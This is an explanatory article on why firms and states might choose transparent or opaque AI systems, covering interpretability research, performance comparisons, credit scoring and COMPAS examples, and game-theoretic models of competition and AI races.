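# Incentives to Adopt Transparent AI When Opaque Systems Perform Better

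## What makes an AI system transparent or opaque?

An AI system is transparent when a particular audience can inspect and understand how it gets from input to output. It is opaque when that audience cannot, either because the process is too complex or because somebody keeps it secret. Most current AI is built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit past examples. Engineers do not write the rules themselves, and the numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. Banks use such systems to judge loan applicants, health insurers use them to predict how long a patient will need care, and armed forces use them to pick out objects in video. For many of these jobs, a buyer could instead choose a simpler system that people can read in full. If the opaque system does the job better, the buyer has to weigh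 its better performance against the benefits of being able to read the simpler one.

"Transparent" and "opaque" have no fixed meanings when applied to AI. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used the related term "interpretability" for several different ideas, often without defining it, and urged anyone making a claim about interpretability to define the term first.

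### Three lenders

Suppose three banks receive the same application. The first adds up points on a published scorecard, the second runs the application through a large neural network, and the third applies a short formula that it refuses to show outsiders.

The scorecard has a real counterpart in Germany. SCHUFA, a private credit agency with data on some 68 million people, now publishes a score between 100 and 999 that is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. According to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, it replaced a method that used about 250 pieces of data. Someone with no record of missed payments gets 264 points on that criterion. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. A person who also knows their points for the other eleven criteria can add them up to get the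 score the bank sees.

A neural network multiplies the applicant's data by a set of numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats the process layer after layer with new weights, perhaps millions in all. The bank's engineers can print every weight, but no single weight stands for "missed payments" the way the 264 points do.

To an applicant, the secret formula looks the same as the neural network, since both return a number without reasons. The best-known example of a secret formula is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) interprets its documentation as describing a model that people could understand if the company released it. SCHUFA's old score is a more mixed case. According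 to a court ruling in the Bavarian state's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), SCHUFA treated its algorithms and weights as trade secrets and withheld them even from people who formally asked for them. But SCHUFA says its scoring uses both logistic regression, a weighted sum that would fit on a sheet of paper, and gradient tree boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and usually would not fit.

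A model can be opaque because it is secret or because it is complex. Suppose two banks keep their models secret, one a short formula and the other a neural network. If both banks published everything, the formula would become transparent but the network would stay opaque. As Rudin points out, outsiders at least know which variables go into a complex but public model and can study its parts. They may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple model that is kept secret. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, because competitors can work out a very short formula from its outputs. A firm that wants to keep its formula secret therefore has a reason to make it more complicated than the task requires.

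In an influential 2016 analysis, Jenna Burrell added technical illiteracy to complexity and secrecy as causes of opacity. A model may be public and simple enough for a statistician to understand, yet incomprehensible to the person it affects. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone matches a remedy to each cause: partial disclosure where the system is complex, expert interpretation where the audience lacks training, and a challenge to the justification where somebody is withholding information. The claim that opacity is usually a choice seems right for COMPAS and for many systems in insurance and government. It fits large language models less well, and Cofone accepts that even their engineers often cannot say why a given input produced a given output.

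The word "illiteracy" also doesn't cover some limits that experts face. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) calls a model opaque in practice when experts could understand any part of it but never get through the whole, because it has too many connections or because the developer retrains it before they finish. A system is opaque in principle when nobody is in a position to understand it, for instance because its layers have no meaning that a human can identify. According to the paper, most large machine-learning systems are opaque in both ways.

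### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that people can follow its actual calculation. Rudin gives a five-line example that estimates the chance of a new arrest within three years of release. Being aged 18 to 24 adds a point, for example, and being 40 or older subtracts one. The estimated risk is 26.9% for a total of 0, 50% for a total of 1 and 73.1% for a total of 2. (The values follow the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-(s-1)})$, where $s$ is the total.) A machine-learning algorithm chose the lines and the points, but a person can apply the model by hand.

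Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take its inputs and numbers and work through every step in a reasonable time. Decomposability is a weaker property that requires only that each input, number and calculation make sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three properties and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can simulate them.

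A model's type guarantees very little about its transparency. Lipton argues that a linear formula with thousands of terms can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a short formula can mislead a reader who takes its weights at face value. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

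An interpretable model does not have to be small. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a bird photograph with stored examples (this head resembles that sparrow's head) and adds up the similarities to name the species. These comparisons determine the answer, but the similarity scores come from ordinary neural-network layers, so a person can follow only the end of the calculation. Rudin accepts that interpretability is a spectrum and that its definition has to change with the field.

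A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The neural-network bank might train a small linear model to imitate the network for applicants similar to the one it rejected, then report which factors have the largest weights in the small model. This approach appeals to the bank because it can keep the network, with whatever performance it brings, and still give the applicant an explanation.

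A separate explanation of an opaque network may be wrong. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the network in every case could replace it, so any separate explanation worth having must differ from the network in some cases. An applicant assessed by the network cannot tell whether their own case is one of them. Even an explanation that matches the network's outputs may misdescribe how the network produced them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS does not appear to be linear. A linear imitation can therefore use race to reproduce scores that the original computed without it. Rudin shows that ProPublica's method could not settle whether COMPAS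 depends on race, but does not show that COMPAS ignores it.

Some post-hoc explanations avoid this problem by making a narrower claim. A bank can check the statement "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" by running the altered application through the network, and it may be exactly true. But it is only a small part of the truth, because a better-paid job might also have worked, and the bank has no good way of knowing which change would have been easier for this applicant. Heat maps that mark the parts of an image a network responded to have a similar weakness. Rudin shows two for the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

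Language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit neither description neatly. Many of them write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text is one of the inputs the model uses to compute its answer, so some of the reasoning can happen in the text. But the model also does a great deal of calculation internally, and nothing guarantees that the text reports it. Lipton raised the same worry about an older system, in which researchers trained one model to play a game and another to explain the first model's strategy, using human players' explanations as the target. The explanations could be plausible without describing how the first model chose its moves.

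### Transparent to whom?

Each of these judgements depends on the audience. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) covers four groups: developers, users, deployers and affected parties. When firms and states use systems against competitors, two more audiences matter: regulators or auditors, and rivals, who may copy whatever they can read.

| | Applicant | Auditor with full access | Rival bank |
|---|---|---|---|
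| Published scorecard | Can follow it, with some effort | Can follow it | Can follow it and copy it |
| Neural network | Cannot follow it | Can see every number but cannot follow the calculation | Cannot follow it; can copy it only if the bank releases it |
| Secret formula | Cannot see it | Can follow it | Cannot see it |

The auditor's column separates secrecy from complexity and shows that a firm can open a system to an inspector without revealing it to competitors. SCHUFA's old score worked roughly like this. People who asked about their score learned the general method, such as "logistic regression", but not which details counted or how much (Blasek, 2025). Outside experts and the supervisory authority saw more. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) proposes a similar design principle, with a different level of access for each role and limits on what non-creators see where intellectual property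 is at stake.

SCHUFA describes its new credit score as completely transparent, but people still complain about it. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, collects cases from advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people could not find out why their rating had dropped and got only general replies when they asked. The cases were selected because they were striking, so they do not show how common the problem is. They also include two different kinds of complaint. Customers who object to losing points for switching providers understand the scorecard well enough but think it unfair, a debate that would have been impossible with a secret score. The score is still opaque, however, to a customer who cannot tell which criterion changed. Banks also consider more than the score, so an applicant may be able to recalculate it exactly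 and still not know why the bank refused the loan.

Cofone proposes that firms release figures on approvals and errors to the public, validation studies to regulators, and code to auditors who sign a confidentiality agreement. The public figures are valuable, and they show how often a system goes wrong and for whom. But they do not show how the system gets from input to output, so they do not make it transparent in the strict sense used here.

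### Who builds, who uses and who pays

The developer builds a system and the deployer uses it. SCHUFA developed its credit score, and banks deploy it; a software company developed COMPAS, and courts deploy it. The distinction matters because a deployer may not understand the system it uses. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects that many do not know COMPAS omits it.

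When a system fails, the harm to the organisation using it is the private cost of the failure, and the harm to other people is the external cost. A bank bears most of the loss itself when it lends to someone who never repays. But if it turns away someone who would have repaid, the applicant may lose a house, while the bank loses a little interest and probably never learns of its mistake.

AI systems can do great harm to people outside the companies that sell or use them when those people have little power to object. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms contain at least one mistake (about 73%, if the errors are independent). A prisoner could spend years longer in prison because of one mistake, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Cofone gives the example of nH Predict, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to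 predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, and the denial rate for such care more than doubled. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in five hundred appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong was presumably lower than nine in ten.

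Military systems have the same structure, but the stakes are higher. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who checks the video first may lose a few minutes to the mistake, but a weapon that uses the same system to select and attack targets without further approval may kill a bystander.

Firms and armed forces often have to choose between a transparent system and an opaque one that performs better. The performance gap is the difference between the best transparent system and the best opaque one on the same task at the same cost. Rudin doubts that the gap is large in many of the areas where people assume one. Where the gap is real, an organisation that chooses the transparent system gives up the extra performance itself. In return it is more likely to catch failures, but the more of the harm from those failures would fall on others, the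 more of the benefit goes to them.

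## Do opaque systems perform better, and by how much?

How much better opaque systems perform depends on the task. The gap is usually small for predictions from a table of facts about people, such as who will repay a loan. It is very large for language and for most work with images, and researchers still disagree about it in financial markets. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman claimed that accurate prediction usually takes a model that people cannot read. Rudin, in her paper against black boxes, calls this a myth, at least as a general rule. Both have good evidence, but much of it comes from different kinds of task.

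### Breiman's case for complex models

Breiman's favourite readable model was the decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction. He showed Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials, with one branch for a slow district. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people there were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

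His alternative was the random forest, which grows 50 or 100 trees with some randomness in each and lets them vote. It has no single flowchart to show to a judge, so he gave it an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, compared the two on ten datasets. These are the percentages of test cases that each got wrong on five of them:

| Task | Single tree | Random forest |
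|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Types of glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest made about a quarter as many mistakes as the tree on letters, but it barely helped with diabetes. Eight facts about a patient probably don't settle whether they have diabetes, however cleverly a model combines them, whereas a picture of a digit nearly always shows which digit it is. (The glass data do not fit this pattern so well, though with only 214 samples they are weak evidence either way.)

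The single trees came from CART, an algorithm that Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984. CART chooses each question because it looks best at that point, and never checks whether a different opening question would have led to a better tree. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman mistook the limits of CART for the limits of trees. Modern computers can search for the best small model directly. In her earlier paper Rudin writes the search as

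$$\min_{f}\left(\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{size of } f\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of complexity. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the model gains another rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The problem is very hard in the worst case, but an algorithm called CORELS solved it in under a minute for arrest records from Broward County, Florida. The answer was a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences, and it predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. That is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS. It says little about complexity, though, because by Rudin's own account COMPAS is not a machine-learning model and experts designed it by hand.

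Breiman's other example of a simple model was linear regression, which is also easy to beat. A linear model has to change the predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

In a model with a separate curve for each input, the risk of rearrest can fall with age and level off later, and a reader can still plot each curve to see what that input contributes. Rudin counts such models as simple, and she suspects that Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because he was thinking only of linear models and CART trees.

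Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company now called FICO, was one of the first people to reply to Breiman and had already seen this in lending. On one dataset, all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on the test cases, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac was an exception, but according to Rudin it is the norm.

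### Why one of many good models may be simple

The main theoretical argument against Breiman starts from his own observation that many different models can be about equally accurate. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty, and he noted that many of the regressions usually have errors within 1% of the best. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions, all about equally accurate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell different stories about the same crime. Breiman took it as a warning to statisticians who fit one model and treat it as a description of nature. Rudin and her colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that if a great many models are about equally good, some of them may be readable.

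Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. Let $F$ be the set of models under consideration, $\hat{L}(f)$ the error of model $f$ on the training data, and $\hat{f}$ the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some tolerance $\theta$ of the best:

$$R(F,\theta) = \{f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

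The Rashomon ratio is the share of $F$ that falls inside this set.

The argument starts from noise in the data. Suppose two people fill in identical loan applications, and one later loses her job and defaults. No model could have predicted which of them would default. A very flexible model may memorise who did, but this won't help it with new applicants. When the analyst sees the poor test results, she will restrict herself to simpler models, such as shallower trees. In this smaller class, a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one (this share is called the Rashomon ratio). *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves part of this argument for one kind of linear regression, where noise in the inputs acts like a penalty on large weights and so raises the ratio.

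If a large Rashomon set contains a complicated function, it probably also contains every function close to it, and one of those may be a smoother function from a simpler class. For this to hold, Rudin says, the data must be noisy enough to produce many good models, and the simpler class must be able to approximate the complicated one well.

The argument suggests that an accurate simple model is likely to exist but doesn't guarantee it, and somebody has to choose $\theta$. A difference of half a percentage point may seem trivial to a researcher, but for a lender with a million applications a year it means 5,000 more wrong decisions. People who agree on the figures can therefore still disagree about whether there is a performance gap.

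Semenova and colleagues also looked at 52 real datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In every case, error fell at first, then stayed roughly level while the Rashomon ratio dropped, so the extra models were mostly bad ones. This is evidence that added complexity soon stops reducing error within those families, but it doesn't compare the best small tree with the best neural network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a more practical test, which is to run several very different algorithms on the same data. If they all do about equally well, a simple model that matches them probably exists and is worth looking for.

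The argument fails when a complicated rule produces the labels without noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that this happens when someone trains a simple model to imitate an opaque one. A bank that trains a simple model to imitate its neural network may lose a lot of accuracy, even if a simple model trained on the actual repayments would have been as accurate as the network.

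### Lending and other tabular data

In 2018 FICO ran a public competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default from credit data, and then to explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on these data. She was a contestant, and this was one dataset whose inputs already had clear meanings, but later experiments on newer FICO data gave similar results, as did Hoadley's work seventeen years before the competition. Still, according to IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, opaque models such as XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, have become the go-to tools in credit scoring because of their accuracy.

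A broader comparison, which the business school INSEAD has publicised widely, covers nearly 100 datasets, from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* states that a more explainable model would suffice for almost 70% of the datasets "without sacrificing accuracy". INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) repeats the figure.

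The results of the study behind these articles seem to be almost the opposite. Sofie Goethals and David Martens of the University of Antwerp and Theodoros Evgeniou of INSEAD trained models on three-quarters of each of 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and tested them on the rest. The opaque models were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, support vector machines (which can draw curved boundaries between two groups), and any tree, rule set or linear model with more than 50 parts. The simple models were the same three readable types (trees, rule sets and linear models), limited to seven parts. The best opaque model beat the best simple one on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). The simple model did at least as well on the other 28 (31%).

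The two figures are compatible only if "without sacrificing accuracy" means "with a small loss", and the INSEAD articles give no threshold for what counts as small. The size of the gap is more informative than the number of wins. The gap was small on most datasets, but the opaque models were far ahead on a few and the simple models were well ahead on a few others. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The researchers chose each side's best model by its results on the test data, which tends to favor the side with more models, in this case the opaque one. The limit of seven parts also rules out many of the additive models that Rudin would recommend, so 31% may well be too low.

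Results depend heavily on which interpretable model a study uses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 137 where the task was to predict a quantity, such as a price, two methods consistently did best: explainable boosting machines, which are additive models with curves built from many small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. On the 79 yes-or-no tasks, no method was reliably best, and the properties of a dataset did not help much in predicting which one would win. All sixteen methods are interpretable, so the results don't measure the gap to opaque systems. But they suggest that a study whose only transparent model is linear will exaggerate the gap, especially when the task is to predict a quantity. Good simple models can also take longer to find, since the methods that did the most to keep their models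 small took much longer to train.

In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

The strongest recent evidence that opaque systems perform better comes from tabular foundation models. These large neural networks are trained in advance on millions of artificial tables and can then fill in a new table's missing outcomes without further training. Hollmann, Müller, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, reported that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, their system, TabPFN, took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. This is hard to reconcile with Rudin's remark in the same year that complex neural networks had not made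 a dent in a multitude of noisy problems. But the main comparison was with other opaque methods, so it doesn't show how far a good additive model would have fallen behind, and even a consistent advantage may be small.

All of these studies hold the data fixed, but in real projects people change the data as they go. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using dispatchers' notes and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the engineers could read the simpler models, they noticed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data were produced. Fixing these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. This is a strong argument for building a readable model at some stage, but a weaker one for deploying it, since an opaque model could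 also learn from the corrected data.

### Images and language

Interpretable models have made much less progress with images and hardly any with language. A scorecard is readable largely because its inputs already mean something. Missed payments are a reason to refuse a loan, but even a short list of important pixels wouldn't explain why a model classified a photograph as a chair. A system has to construct useful features such as edges, legs and seats before it can classify an image, and neural networks are very good at this. Breiman reports that one of the best entries in a 1992 competition to read handwritten digits needed thousands of geometric features and more than 1,000 trees to reduce its error rate to 0.7%.

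Rudin attributes the advantage of complicated models on some tasks to low noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair isn't random, so there is a right answer for a complicated model to find, and fewer models come close to it. This explanation works well for images. It is less convincing for language, which she puts in the same category, because many different words could come next in most sentences. Her argument also requires a class of simple models that approximates the complicated class, and this condition probably matters more for language. No known scorecard or small tree comes close to the behaviour of a large language model.

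The bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with stored examples is a partial exception. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are built from, though they are harder to train and only their last step is readable. Nobody has an equivalent for a general-purpose chatbot, so a buyer who wants a system that drafts contracts or writes software has no practical fully interpretable option. The realistic alternative is a language model that is somewhat easier to monitor, for example because its developer has made some sacrifice to keep its written reasoning readable.

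### Stock returns

Stock prices are a hard test for the Rashomon argument. Returns are extremely noisy, so simple models should do well if the argument is right. INSEAD Knowledge mentions Morgan Stanley analysts who found that they did, using rules such as buying shares in companies that look cheap, have done badly recently and are not too large.

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou reached the opposite conclusion in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024). They tried to predict the monthly return of the American stock market from 15 standard indicators. Using a method called random Fourier features, they put random combinations of these indicators through wave-shaped functions to create as many as 12,000 new variables. They then estimated a weight for each variable from as little as twelve months of data, with a penalty on large weights to restrain the model. Forecasts and trading results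 on new data generally improved as the number of variables grew, although textbooks say that such a model will memorise the noise and fail. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, simple models understate how predictable returns are.

Stefan Nagel's *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) disputes what the model had learned. When the variables vastly outnumber the months, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the returns in the training window, with more weight on months when the indicators were similar to today's. In a one-year window, those are mostly the latest months. The complex model therefore does something close to momentum trading (buying after the market has risen), with smaller bets when the indicators are volatile. That strategy happened to make money in the historical data. When Nagel ran the method on artificial data in which rises tend to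 be followed by falls, it produced the same momentum strategy and did badly.

If Nagel is right, a rule that fits in one sentence could have earned much of the complex model's profit, and investors who mistook the model's complexity for insight did not know what they were betting on. Kelly and Malamud have defended their result. Nagel's objection is strongest for short training windows, and it does not show that complex models fail in other kinds of trading, such as choosing among thousands of individual shares.

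### What if people have to use the system?

Accuracy on stored test cases is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to how a system performs in use. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears in images from mobile machines and describes the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. A network like this may score well on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and then do much worse at a hospital with different machines. Someone who could follow the network's calculation would have had a good chance of noticing that it used the word.

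In medicine, the system usually advises a doctor, and the patient's health depends on what the doctor does. The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy should still come first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) make the same charge against putting accuracy first, arguing that a more accurate system can do patients less good if doctors ignore or misread it. Experts are especially prone to reject an algorithm's advice once they have seen it make even a small mistake, and more so if they can't see how it works.

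If doctors follow a readable system more often than an opaque one, this could outweigh a real performance gap. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a doctor alone is right in 80% of cases, an opaque system in 90% and a readable one in 86%. If she follows the opaque system in a random half of cases, she will be right 85% of the time ($0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 80$). If she follows the readable one in a random 90% of cases, she will be right 85.4% of the time. The result depends on how much more often she follows the readable system, and on whether she follows it in the right cases.

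Hatherley and colleagues did not test their argument in a trial, and some of the evidence they cite counts against it. In one study of citizens' juries, participants were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

The experiments that come closest to testing whether people who can read a model will catch its errors cast doubt on that assumption. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see its inputs and weights, while others saw the same model as a black box. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. They were also worse at spotting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently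 because they had too much information to take in. The volunteers were members of the public, and doctors reading scans might behave differently.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations from the system made no significant difference. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the system. To test Hatherley and colleagues' claim directly, a hospital would have to randomly assign doctors to a more accurate opaque system or a less accurate readable one, then follow the patients. Until a hospital does this, a deployer who cares only about average accuracy might respond to these results by taking the doctor out of the decision instead of making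 the system readable.

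## Why can competition make everyone choose opaque systems?

A hospital choosing a diagnostic system can weigh accuracy against readability largely without considering what other hospitals choose. A trading firm or an AI developer also has to consider its rivals' choices, because a small performance gap may decide who gets the trade or the customer. Each firm may then choose an opaque system even though all of them would do better if none did.

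Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that something like this has already happened across the AI industry, and that firms and governments come to see transparency as something that slows them down when the first firm to market takes most of the reward. Among other examples, Tran cites Tesla, which uses opaque neural networks to drive its cars when it could have used separate modules or hand-written rules. This example doesn't prove the argument, because Tesla might have made the same choice without any competitors if its engineers thought the networks drove better. The effect of competition is easier to see in a made-up case where the technology stays the same.

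### Two rivals and one prize

Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth 100. If they use the same kind of system, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one system is opaque and the other transparent, the opaque one wins 60% of the time. The competitive edge, meaning the rise in the chance of winning that the performance gap brings, is therefore 10 percentage points. An opaque system also has accidents, which cost its user 4 on average and cost outsiders 20. The firms can expect these payoffs, with firm A's first:

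| | B transparent | B opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **A transparent** | 50, 50 | 40, 56 |
| **A opaque** | 56, 40 | 46, 46 |

If B is transparent, A gets 50 from a transparent system and 56 from an opaque one, which is 60% of the prize of 100 minus 4 for accidents. If B is opaque, A gets 40 from a transparent system and 46 from an opaque one. A therefore gains 6 by choosing the opaque system whatever B does, and the same is true for B. When both choose opaque systems, they get 46 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both were transparent, because their advantages cancel out and each still loses 4 to accidents.

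Game theorists call a choice dominant if it is best whatever the other player does. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players have a dominant choice, but they end up worse off than if both had chosen differently. The name comes from a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, although both would do better if they both stayed silent.

When both firms are opaque, outsiders lose 40, ten times as much as either firm loses, but neither firm takes this into account when it decides. If accidents cost the firms nothing, each would get 50 whether both were transparent or both were opaque. They would have no reason to negotiate, and outsiders would still lose 40. How much the firms want an agreement depends on how much of the harm they bear themselves.

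The general rule is short. Let $V$ be the prize, $\Delta$ the competitive edge and $k$ the private cost of opacity. Switching to an opaque system raises a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 60% against a transparent rival and from 40% to 50% against an opaque one. The increase is $\Delta$ in both cases, so opacity pays when

$$V \times \Delta > k$$

Here that means 10 is greater than 4. A charge on opaque systems, perhaps through liability for accidents, would add to the 4. Any charge above 6 makes transparency the better choice, and since both firms then choose it, neither pays the charge. With a prize of 1,000, the same edge is worth 100, so the charge has to exceed 96. Research could also make transparency the better choice by shrinking the edge, which would have to fall below 4 points for the smaller prize and below 0.4 points for the larger one.

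The usual economic remedy for harm to outsiders is to charge for it in full. A charge of 20 is more than enough to deter opacity when the prize is 100, but far too small when the prize is 1,000. The opaque firm's extra winnings come out of its rival's expected winnings, and a charge based on accidents does not include that loss.

Two features of the example make opacity look worse than it may be. One is that the private cost stays at 4 however large the prize is. If the winner could also lose the contract after an accident, the private cost would grow with the prize. If that cost were 4% of the prize, opacity would be profitable only if it raised the chance of winning by more than 4 percentage points, whether the prize was 100 or 1,000. Large prizes are therefore most dangerous when the winner can keep them after an accident.

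The example also assumes that nobody else cares who wins. If the opaque system wins a hospital contract because it finds more tumours, patients benefit, and a charge that pushed both firms towards the transparent system would remove that benefit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the similar example of a price war, in which every firm would prefer a truce but customers are mostly better off without one. Whether outsiders should want the firms to escape their dilemma depends on how the harm opaque systems do to them compares with the benefit they get from better performance.

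### When assurance is enough

Now suppose each firm gets a bonus of 8, but only if both are transparent. Perhaps customers buy more once they can inspect every product on the market.

| | B transparent | B opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **A transparent** | 58, 58 | 40, 56 |
| **A opaque** | 56, 40 | 46, 46 |

If A expects B to choose the transparent system, A should do the same, since 58 is more than 56. If A expects B to choose the opaque system, A should still choose the opaque one, since 46 is more than 40. There are now two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), both firms transparent or both opaque, in which neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

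Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two motives for defecting in such games greed and fear. Greed is what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates, and fear is what a player saves by defecting against someone who defects. Both are 6 in the first table. The bonus lowers greed to −2 but leaves fear at 6, so neither firm wants to take advantage of the other, but either may still choose an opaque system to protect itself.

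Assurance can therefore be enough, though it has to be fairly strong. If A thinks B will be transparent with probability $p$, transparency is A's better choice when $8p > 6$, which means A must be more than 75% sure of B. A bonus of 12 would lower the threshold to 50%, and a bonus of 24 would lower it to 25%. Without a bonus, no amount of assurance helps, because a firm certain of its rival's transparency would still gain 6 by being opaque.

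*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists other ways to make cooperation stable, including binding commitments and repeating the game. Suppose the two firms compete for a series of contracts, with no bonus. Each stays transparent until the other goes opaque, and then both stay opaque for good. A firm that goes opaque first gains 6 once and loses 4 in every later contest, which isn't worth doing if there is at least a 60% chance of another contest after each one. With prizes of 1,000, the firm would gain 96 and still lose only 4 in each later contest, so the chance of another contest has to be at least 96%. Two firms competing for a prize big enough to end the competition are therefore poorly placed to keep each other transparent this way. Lenders who compete for thousands of similar customers every year are well placed to do so, provided each can tell what kind of system the other is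 using.

### Models of AI races

Researchers have mostly modelled races to build powerful AI, in which developers give up safety precautions for speed. The results apply to transparency only to the extent that transparency slows developers down and helps prevent accidents.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

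If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning, but makes its system riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more teams in the race there are fewer of those cases, so each team has less to lose by cutting safety. Higher enmity also makes cuts more attractive, because it makes winning more valuable compared with letting someone else win.

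Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With $\mu=1$, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest, and the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
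|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

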